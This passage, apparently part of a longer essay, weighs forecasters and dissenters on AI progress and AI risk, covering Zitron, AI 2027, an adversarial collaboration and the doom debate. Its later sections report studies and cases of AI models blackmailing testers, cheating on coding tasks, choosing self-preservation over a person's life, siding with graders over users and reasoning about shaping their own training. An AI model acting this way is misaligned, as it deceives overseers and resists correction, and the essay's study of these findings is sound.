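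Luu objects most to Zitron's certainty. Someone who always says 99 percent has to be right about three times in four just to match the Brier score of someone who always says 50 percent. Luu thinks Zitron's wording implies far more confidence than 99 percent, and notes that he himself has never been wrong about anything he was nearly that sure of. Zitron wrote an insult rather than a probability, and perhaps he would have said 80 percent if asked for a number, but readers can't credit him for doubts he didn't express.

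Some of Zitron's statements also contradict one another. He said that Google was so desperate for growth that it was forcing AI into everything, and that its target for AI users was absurd. The programmer Dennis Snell pointed out to Luu that a company forcing AI into everything could easily reach such a target. In December 2024 Zitron said AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Together, these statements imply hardly any progress since late 2023, yet by mid-2026 he was admitting some. The Argument adds that he criticises AI companies both for building too many data centres and for failing to build the ones they planned. If they are failing to build them, building too many is less of a problem.

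The same article compares the reasons Zitron gave in 2024 and 2026 for the same conclusion. At first he argued that businesses were hardly using AI and that the models could not get much better, which the article's writer found plausible at the time. After the models had improved and businesses had begun paying for AI, he put more weight on the possibility that companies were misstating their revenue. He compared OpenAI with the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, while saying that he had no proof.

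At some point Zitron became more reluctant to put dates on his predictions. Luu quotes him as saying "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", though Zitron stood by his earlier prediction and wanted instead to define what the end of the bubble would consist of. After that, Luu found fewer dated claims and more unfalsifiable ones, and wondered whether the failed predictions had caused the change.

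Luu's finding needs a qualification, because Zitron's *AI Is Slowing Down* (2026) states what would have to happen for him to be wrong. The industry would need at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030, and Anthropic would need $174 billion a year by 2029 to pay for the computing it has ordered. Both conditions have deadlines, and the second could be settled early, since OpenAI and Anthropic together were already earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. Zitron has not said how much he would concede if Anthropic reached that figure.

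The same article contains a mistake that weakens Zitron's case. He multiplies 190 gigawatts of planned data centres by $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt and gets $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, when the correct product is $15.2 trillion to $19 trillion. Luu quotes another programmer, Juho Snellman, who believes that the errors in Zitron's articles are so one-sided that they must be deliberate. Luu also describes a spreadsheet in which Zitron estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $3.6 billion, skipping some days, counting others twice and treating two months as one. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found that the company's figures made sense once he had corrected the dates. The data-centre mistake shows that not all of the errors favour Zitron, though one such mistake does not refute Snellman.

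Zitron seems not to have replied to Luu directly. When Vanity Fair asked him about his wrong predictions since 2024, he said he had learned a lot in those two years (Heer, 2026, *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*). In a Reddit comment that Luu quotes, Zitron calls his work thorough and says this frustrates people who don't do thorough work. In his manifesto, he tells critics who say he never uses AI that he tries it from time to time. One system took half an hour to help him fix a Minecraft add-on, and he accepts that such tools can speed up small tasks. The Argument's writer tries harder to make the systems succeed, asking them to reproduce academic papers and put coding projects online.

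Zitron complained in *Premium* (November 2026) that people who call a bubble early are told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". He has a point about crashes, which are hard to time. That defence is weaker for his claims about what AI can do. A friend of Luu's remarked that the models of 2026 would have to turn out no better than those of 2024 for Zitron to have been early about capability.

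Some of Zitron's interests are public. He says that he has no money in the stock market, but also that the newsletter and podcast are now his business, with nearly 115,000 subscribers. These interests are a guide to which of his claims to check first, and Luu checked them. Luu rates his reasoning as about average for the futurists and closest to Ray Kurzweil's, except that Zitron predicts no progress where Kurzweil predicts endless progress. Luu also compares him with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass famine in 1968 and said in 2015 that his language would be "even more apocalyptic today". A crash may still prove Zitron right about the money, but as Luu notes, it would not undo what the models can already do.

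### Daniel Kokotajlo and AI 2027

Kokotajlo dissented in the other direction. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of the next five years. He expected entertaining but erratic chatbots in 2022 that intellectuals would consider shallow, enormous hype and training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023, and useful AI assistants by 2026. He wrongly expected AI to take until 2025 to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Meta had a system playing at a high level in November 2022.

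A reader in 2021 could see that the essay contained specific, dated predictions and that Kokotajlo admitted many details would be wrong. But he had no track record yet, so the reader could not have known that he would do better than other people writing confident stories about the future.

His next long forecast was *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project. In this scenario, AI takes over programming in early 2027 and within about a year reaches superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the best people at every mental task. Lifland explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median date when the team began writing in 2024. His median had moved later by publication, but redating the scenario would have been a lot of work, and everyone on the team still thought 2027 was one of the most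 likely years. As a result, many readers took from the title an earlier date than Kokotajlo's own best guess.

The team graded its 2025 predictions publicly and strictly. Progress averaged 75 percent of the predicted pace across all 15 measured predictions, but seven of those concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo also averaged by category and put that lower figure, about 65 percent, first. They also admitted that a graph published with the scenario contained an error. They reported that progress on the length of programming tasks AI can complete was slightly ahead of the curve they had meant to draw, but at 66 percent of the pace of the curve they had drawn. By August 2026 they put overall progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

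Their forecasts moved later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. The table gives their median dates for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

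Kokotajlo and Lifland gave ranges as well as dates. In August, Kokotajlo's tenth and ninetieth percentiles were January 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland's were June 2027 and October 2070. Lifland thought the true date might be decades away, so moving the median by half a year was a small change for him.

They also gave reasons. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) credits the April revision mainly to new data from METR, which led both men to estimate that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the task length an automated coder would have to manage, from three years of human work to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. Readers can check the METR data but have to take his impression of the model on trust.

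The largest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. Even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the team's, had put the chance of such a large effect by then at less than 4 percent. In August Kokotajlo had given AI able to replace the best human researchers only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Now the whole team thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They said that the model had been wrong and listed possible causes, but couldn't yet choose between them.

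Superforecasters seldom move this far at once, but evidence that a forecaster had given only a 4 percent chance should cause a large change. However, much of the case for the change depends on one estimate, and METR said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the estimate is wrong, the November revision will look like an overreaction. Three revisions in the same direction in one year don't prove much either, because if each were equally likely to go either way, all three would agree a quarter of the time.

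Lifland and colleagues have an interest in the forecast too, because they argue that companies should urgently pause or slow down, and an earlier date strengthens that case. But in 2025 they published later dates, which weakened it. Nobody will know until at least the end of 2027 whether their main forecast was right.

### What famous cases leave out

People remember these dissenters because they were dramatically right, dramatically wrong or very visible. That can make a trait look like a sign of being right when it isn't. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 dissenters are right, and that half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones make testable claims, so making such claims doesn't indicate who is right. Journalists later celebrate 80 percent of the correct dissenters who can point to a testable claim, but only 10 percent of the correct ones who were vague. They remember 2 percent of the wrong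 ones, whether or not their claims were testable. The famous group then contains about 22 people who were right, 20 of whom made testable claims, and 19 who were wrong, about half of whom did. Among famous dissenters, testable claims are therefore about 1.8 times as common in those who were right as in those who were wrong.

Critics also choose whom to grade. Luu looked into Zitron because somebody was already mocking him, while careful doubters with small audiences are seldom graded. Luu names one such doubter, a programmer who writes as whitequark, whose arguments against AI he finds sound though he disagrees with them.

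Hindsight also affects how people judge dissenters. The neural-network researchers kept their main conclusion through years of discouraging results while changing their account of what networks needed. Zitron has likewise kept his main conclusion since 2024 while changing his account of why the bubble will burst. Someone who knows that neural networks eventually succeeded will call the researchers' persistence perseverance. Evidence that readers could see at the time is a better way to tell the two cases apart. The network researchers published their error rates beside their rivals', while Zitron relied on an outside estimate of Facebook's users that conflicted with Meta's own figures.

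The table's answers to the first three questions therefore come from what the people involved had published, and only the last two depend on later events.

| Case | Testable claims | Search for contrary evidence | Revision | Reasons that held up | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network researchers | Yes: shared public tests, dated bets | Strong: printed rivals' scores | Changed their methods, kept the main idea | The main idea did; layer-by-layer training proved unnecessary | Right |
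| METR's 2025 trial | Yes: a measured effect with a margin of error | Strong: wrote down expectations, tested many explanations | Quick: reported a speed-up and a flaw in its own follow-up | Mostly: the warning not to generalise, and the gap between feeling and measurement | Probably right for early-2025 tools, out of date for later ones |
| Chollet | Yes, though his test for AGI has no date | Strong: paid people to beat his puzzles | Large and public after o3 | The narrow claim about training on more text did; the broad one about language models looks weak | Mixed |
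| Marcus | Yes: several dated bets with named tasks | Mostly looks for failures; conceded Alexander's bet | Some, though he reads successes with tools as support | Those about reliability did; the suggestion of a wall did not | Mixed; main bets open until the ends of 2027 and 2029 |
| Zitron | At first; fewer dates later, with some revenue thresholds | Weak: occasional trials, old studies | Little in the conclusion, much in the reasons | Few so far | Wrong on capability and on his dates; a crash is still possible |
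| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Yes: dated, numerical and graded in public | Strong: published errors and less flattering averages | Frequent, in both directions | Broadly those of 2021; the 2025 model failed to foresee the recent acceleration | Good on 2021 to 2026; *AI 2027* still open |

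## Case histories from disputes over AI risk

Disputes over what AI can do usually end when someone builds a better system and tests it, but the main dispute over risk may never end that way. If AI wipes out humanity, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. If the century passes safely, people who gave disaster a 20 percent chance can fairly point out that they gave safety 80 percent. Observers may therefore have to judge the participants by their conduct and arguments for as long as the dispute lasts.

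It isn't obvious which side is dissenting. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a large survey in which roughly 40 percent of AI researchers gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10 percent chance. Someone who is almost sure of doom is therefore a dissenter, and someone who says the risk is practically zero is one too, though less clearly.

### Eight weeks of organised argument

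In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which opponents try to agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the eight-week project, which had 22 participants. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent in the institute's 2022 tournament. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

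Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

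| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60 percent of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
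| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups barely converged, and little of the change came from argument. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Only one cited a better understanding of a relevant fact, the rate at which other species died out after humans appeared.

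Poor understanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the two sides. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched the other side's own account. People can summarize an argument well without understanding it deeply, though, and some participants complained that their opponents had misunderstood them.

Both sides used the same form of argument. Sceptics said that many things would all have to go wrong before AI could kill everyone, while worried participants said that many things would all have to go right for people to survive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disaster needs five steps, each 50 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened. Its chance is 0.5⁵, about 3 percent. If survival instead needs five successes, each 80 percent likely, its chance is 0.8⁵, about 33 percent, which leaves 67 percent for disaster. The arithmetic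 is correct in both cases, so checking it won't settle which list of steps describes the world.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the choice between such lists to starting points that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried participants from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see AI systems do something dangerous.

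The groups also disagreed about timing. Over a thousand years, they gave similar chances of very bad outcomes, a category that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. For the period before 2100, the worried group put the chance at 35 percent and the sceptics at 7.6 percent. The choice of outcome matters too. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt said he broadly shared the worried group's estimates but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome of some kind. An observer who hears two people give very different "risks from AI" should check that they mean the same event and the same period.

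The signs from earlier sections don't show which of these groups to trust more. People on both sides stated probabilities, named cruxes and explained their revisions, and the organisers had picked them partly for being good at that. The sceptics put in more than twice the hours, but most of them came from the same pool of superforecasters who had underestimated AI progress in 2022. An observer who trusts both groups equally still has to decide how to combine their estimates of 20 percent and 0.12 percent. The ordinary average is about 10 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to very small probabilities, is equivalent to about 1.7 percent.

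### What would have changed their minds

The organisers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four. Rosenberg and colleagues then scored each question as McCaslin and colleagues did, by how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would remove on average.

Each group's most informative question due to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. The answer would remove 2.4 percent of the median worried participant's uncertainty and none of the median sceptic's. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the probability of extinction at 5 percent or more, and the answer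 would remove 1.2 percent of the median sceptic's uncertainty. People may defer to their peers out of loyalty, but they may also expect that new evidence would be the reason if trusted colleagues changed their minds.

Some popular topics had no informational value for the median person in either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by 4 percent a year until 2030 and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. Participants also disagreed about what explosive growth would mean for AI risk. If world output grew by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 would worry more, eight would worry less and four would not change their forecasts. Some thought such growth would prove people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would prove dangerous AI was close.

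The institute explains in its summary why no single question did better. If the answer to any one question would bring the two sides together, they would already disagree less.

The question whose answer would narrow the gap for the most pairs is whether METR or a similar organisation will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a worried participant they call Yael.

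| | Catastrophe by 2100 | Chance METR finds this | Catastrophe if METR does | Catastrophe if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The gap between the two would widen from about 23 points to 30 if METR finds these abilities and narrow to 19 if it doesn't. Both think the second outcome is more likely, so on average they expect to end up about one point closer, or 5 percent of their disagreement. Almost all of the narrowing would come from Yael becoming less worried after several years without such a finding.

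An onlooker could learn more from the answer than the participants expect to. The median worried participant gave the METR finding a 25 percent chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1 percent. If it happens, the worried group will have given the actual outcome 25 times as much probability as the sceptics did, whereas if it doesn't, the sceptics will have given the outcome only about 1.3 times as much as the worried group. A positive finding would therefore be strong evidence that the worried group better understood the AI of the 2020s. It would be weaker evidence on who is right about risk by 2100, because short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk in the 2022 tournament.

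Another of the 33 questions was whether AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030. The median sceptic put the probability at 20 percent and the median worried participant at 10 percent. AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026, so the sceptics were probably closer, unless the question's exact terms were unusually strict. But neither group had thought the answer mattered much. If AI did solve such problems, the median sceptic would put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12 percent and the median worried participant at 20 percent.

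### Where the experts' reasoning divides

Two other studies looked for the source of the disagreement without bringing opponents together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The models classified each premise as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal claim or a value judgment. The researchers then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and counted 82 percent as real contradictions.

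Guests in the interviews seldom disagreed about present facts and mostly disagreed about causes and the future. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and describe today's technology in much the same way, but they disagree about how fast AI will become powerful and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence can in principle settle such disagreements, unlike a clash of values. However, about three quarters of the speakers' conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise, which the models had to fill in. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

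Field surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that its owners can always turn off, and thinks others exaggerate catastrophic risks. The other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with the ideas behind the worry. Among all respondents, 63 percent either had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew only the name. This is the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and their own survival.

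Field's survey is weak evidence that people doubt AI risk because they haven't read about it. Worried people are more likely to study the subject in the first place, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme where Field worked. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a doubter could make the same complaint about them. The adversarial collaboration is better evidence, because its sceptics did the reading and hardly changed their views. Ignorance may explain some casual doubt about AI risk, but probably not much of the doubt that remains after long study.

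### The Olympiad forecasts

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on AI safety, made forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad that are the best-known attempt to test two views of AI risk against each other. Christiano expected AI to advance fairly smoothly, giving people some warning, while Yudkowsky thought the future was hard to predict and the dangerous step could come suddenly.

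Christiano and Yudkowsky argued in November 2021 about AI's chances of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and early the next year Christiano recorded their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave AI less than an 8 percent chance of winning gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and less than a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for gold. Christiano invited him to publish a higher figure, which would earn him more credit if he was right. Yudkowsky did not, so Christiano treated his forecast as 16 percent.

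Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his estimate of the chance that AI transforms the world by 2040 from 25 percent to about 40, and of a very sudden takeoff from 30 percent to 50. He would also conclude that he had been too sure of his picture of the future. But he warned that the question mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. By the formula for the value of a crux, the question would remove only about 1 percent of his uncertainty about 2040, because he thought a gold so unlikely. Yudkowsky stressed that they had reached this question only after he had named several events that he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ended.

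In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems. Both models scored 35 out of 42, just enough for gold (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI's model had two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access, according to the announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. According to a reader's comment under Christiano's post, Christiano accepted the result. His other forecast held up because neither model solved the sixth problem, which counted as the hardest under his rules.

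Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice as much probability as Christiano had, a likelihood ratio of 2. An observer who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 67 to 33. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, and the observer would have favoured Christiano by only 52 to 48. These figures probably overstate how far the observer should update. One reader objected that neither man had thought about the question for long, and that the winner deserved perhaps 5 percent more weight than before, not twice as much. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

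Other people made better forecasts than Yudkowsky or Christiano. One commenter gave 30 percent, which earns almost as much credit against Yudkowsky as Yudkowsky earned against Christiano. On Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, another commenter had just bet the chance of a gold down from 58 percent to 40. Anyone who credits Yudkowsky for this forecast should give those bettors more credit, and few of them were known for their views on whether AI would kill everyone.

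The gold may also have depended on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. That makes the result weak evidence about progress in the months before July 2025. It is better evidence against a forecast from early 2022, when AI was much further from solving even the easier problems. The gold is evidence about how quickly AI improves at mathematics, not about whether AI systems will want what their developers intend, the question Yudkowsky's case for doom depends on.

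### Can anyone prove the case for doom wrong?

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made that case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training gives AI systems strange and unpredictable motives, and that once these systems are much more capable than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those motives.

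Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no clear predictions about AI systems that exist before the catastrophe. They want a theory that has passed some test on weaker systems, since demanding evidence of a murderous superintelligence would be unreasonable. They say Yudkowsky and Soares count a chatbot's misbehavior as support for the theory, but dismiss its good behavior as little evidence of its motives because developers have trained it to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning could explain away anyone's kindness. A coworker who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

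Barnett and colleagues also reject the book's examples. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases including Anthropic's Claude blackmailing people in tests, Claude cheating on programming tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues call these failings human rather than alien, and therefore better evidence that AI systems resemble the people whose writing they learned from.

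Defenders of the book can reply that the biscuit comparison leaves out why chatbots are friendly. Developers rewarded friendly answers until the system produced them, and nobody trained the colleague this way. If an AI with good motives and an AI with bad ones would both be polite in 99 percent of conversations, a million polite conversations have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they are no evidence for either. A system's behaviour is more informative in situations that training did not cover, or when the system has reason to think nobody is watching.

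Another reply, only partly right, is that two theories can be tested against each other only where they disagree, so if the doom theory and its rival predict the same events until AI can overpower people, the rival is just as hard to test. But someone who says that developers will keep finding and fixing problems could be proved wrong next year and deserves some credit for taking that risk, whereas someone who says that AI may seem friendly or hostile before it kills everyone has ruled out nothing about next year.

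The book also makes several claims, and people can test some of them sooner than others:

- Training gives AI systems motives that their developers did not intend. Researchers can look for these now.
- Safety methods that work on weak systems will fail on strong ones. Researchers can test part of this by checking whether a method that worked on one generation of models still works on the next.
- A far more capable AI with unintended motives would kill everyone. Nobody can test this safely.

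The charge of unfalsifiability is fair against the last claim but much weaker against the others. Barnett and colleagues dispute the middle claim, arguing that cars and planes became safe through repeated trial and correction, and that OpenAI's models became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 for the same reason. They also argue that AI will pass through a long intermediate stage in which it can resist people in some ways but not conquer them, much as Microsoft can today. Yudkowsky and Soares think lessons from that stage may not carry over, because the first system able to kill everyone must be safe before anyone has tested a system like it. The two sides could make this a crux by agreeing on which safety methods to track through the next few generations of models and how often a method may fail.

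The book's comparison between training and evolution is harder to settle. Evolution shaped human motives only through genes, whereas developers adjust every connection in a neural network, so Barnett and colleagues expect training to control motives much more closely. The reply is that fine adjustment doesn't determine which motive the system learns, because two systems with different goals can behave identically on every training example and differ only later.

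An untestable claim can still be true, but people who can't test a claim should seldom be almost sure of it. This is the stronger complaint against a book with such a title. If its supporters put the chance at 20 percent, as the worried group in the adversarial collaboration did, the lack of evidence would be much less of a problem for them.

Readers of Barnett and colleagues soon began discussing motives. One said he found it hard to trust the arguments of people who run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. Another answered that Yudkowsky and Soares would probably lose their income if they announced the risk was low, and that the founders of Mechanize had seemingly formed their views before starting the company. Both observations may be correct, and together they give no reason to trust one side over the other.

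### Holding the other side to the same test

People who say the risk is negligible face the same demand. According to Field, LeCun believes the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero. Koçak and colleagues include several premises in their summary of his podcast argument: personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI, as spam filters block junk mail; breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage; and people have found countermeasures to new technology throughout history.

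LeCun's premises about assistants and the spread of breakthroughs are forecasts that someone could test if he added a date and a measure. For example, he could say how far ahead of its rivals a company would have to stay, and for how long, to change his mind. The historical premise is much weaker than it looks. Humanity has survived every technology so far, but anyone alive to check the record would find that, no matter how dangerous the technologies had been.

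Extreme confidence is hard to shift in either direction. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. To reach even 1 percent, that person would need evidence about ten million times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. Field reports that Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99 percent. To come down to 1 percent, he would need evidence about 9,800 times as likely if AI is safe as if it is dangerous. No test of current systems is likely to produce evidence that strong. The median sceptic made a much more testable commitment than either, starting at 0.1 percent and agreeing to move to 1 percent if METR found the dangerous abilities.

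Barnett and colleagues fall between these extremes. They write that people rarely catch AI systems plotting against them, which implies that catching some would count against their view, but they don't say how many or how serious the plots would have to be. Their reading of the book's examples is also hard to test, because people lie, cheat and kill, so a defender of the idea that AI is like us could call almost any misbehaviour human. To make the idea testable, they would have to describe a behaviour they would accept as alien.

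### Warnings that came before the evidence

Some people who warned about AI described specific behaviour long before anyone could look for it. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal would resist being turned off, because it could not reach that goal once off. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that a system that understood its own training might behave well to stop developers from changing its goals. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, argued that systems trained on human ratings would learn to do whatever scored well, including deceiving the raters.

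Later findings partly match the theory. In "Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs" (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided with the grader more often, as Cotra's argument predicted. But the researchers had planted the beliefs themselves, and siding with a grader is very different from deceiving people or seizing control, the outcomes Cotra warned about.

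In "GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior" (October 2026), Apollo Research reported behavior closer to what Hubinger and colleagues had described. The model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions in training would affect future models. In the theory, a system hides its own goals from its developers, but GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could also preserve bad goals.

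An experiment on Yudkowsky and Soares's list supports Omohundro's prediction. In it, several models chose to let a person die in order to preserve themselves. Anthropic's researchers invented the situation, and Barnett and colleagues are right that users rarely encounter anything like it.

These partial successes count for something, since people who think of AI as a mere tool would not have predicted them. But an observer should also count what the theorists failed to foresee before crediting them. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not expect systems as capable as today's to be so easy to make friendly in ordinary use. Some of the behavior that matches the theorists' predictions may also be imitation, because AI systems learn from text that includes decades of writing about AI that resists its makers.

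The adversarial collaboration helps in weighing such findings because its participants forecast them in advance. One question was whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples, in different fields, of AI models pursuing the goals that instrumental convergence predicts. The median worried participant gave this a 65 percent chance by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 14 percent. If it happens, the worried group will have made the better forecast, having given it nearly five times the probability that the sceptics did. Yet the median person in each group said that the result would not change their forecast of catastrophe. One worried participant thought that such examples were too easy to produce, and one sceptic expected people to respond by refusing to trust AI to act alone.

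### Rivals who signed the same statement

In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology". They argued that AI would change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. Many readers treated the two works as opposing views. That November, Narayanan and Kapoor published "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology" in the magazine Asterisk, written with Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen.

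All five agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that nobody had solved the alignment problem, and that AI should not control critical systems. They supported transparency and outside audits of AI companies, and wanted governments to watch for a company secretly using AI to accelerate its own AI research. They also agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until *strong AGI* arrived, meaning roughly AI that could replace people across the board. They thought strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future, but that it might not arrive in the 2020s.

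Kokotajlo and his colleagues disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether progress will speed up sharply once AI can do AI research. Kokotajlo's group expects that it will, perhaps within a few years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside the laboratory to keep the effects gradual.

The statement is evidence of good faith on both sides, because each team signed sentences that some of its own readers would dislike. Kokotajlo's team conceded that AGI might take longer than this decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that AGI could overturn their account if it came soon. The statement is also more useful than most cruxes from the adversarial collaboration, because the event the teams disagree about would largely settle their dispute. If the latest forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland is right, the two teams will find out much sooner than the people arguing about 2100.
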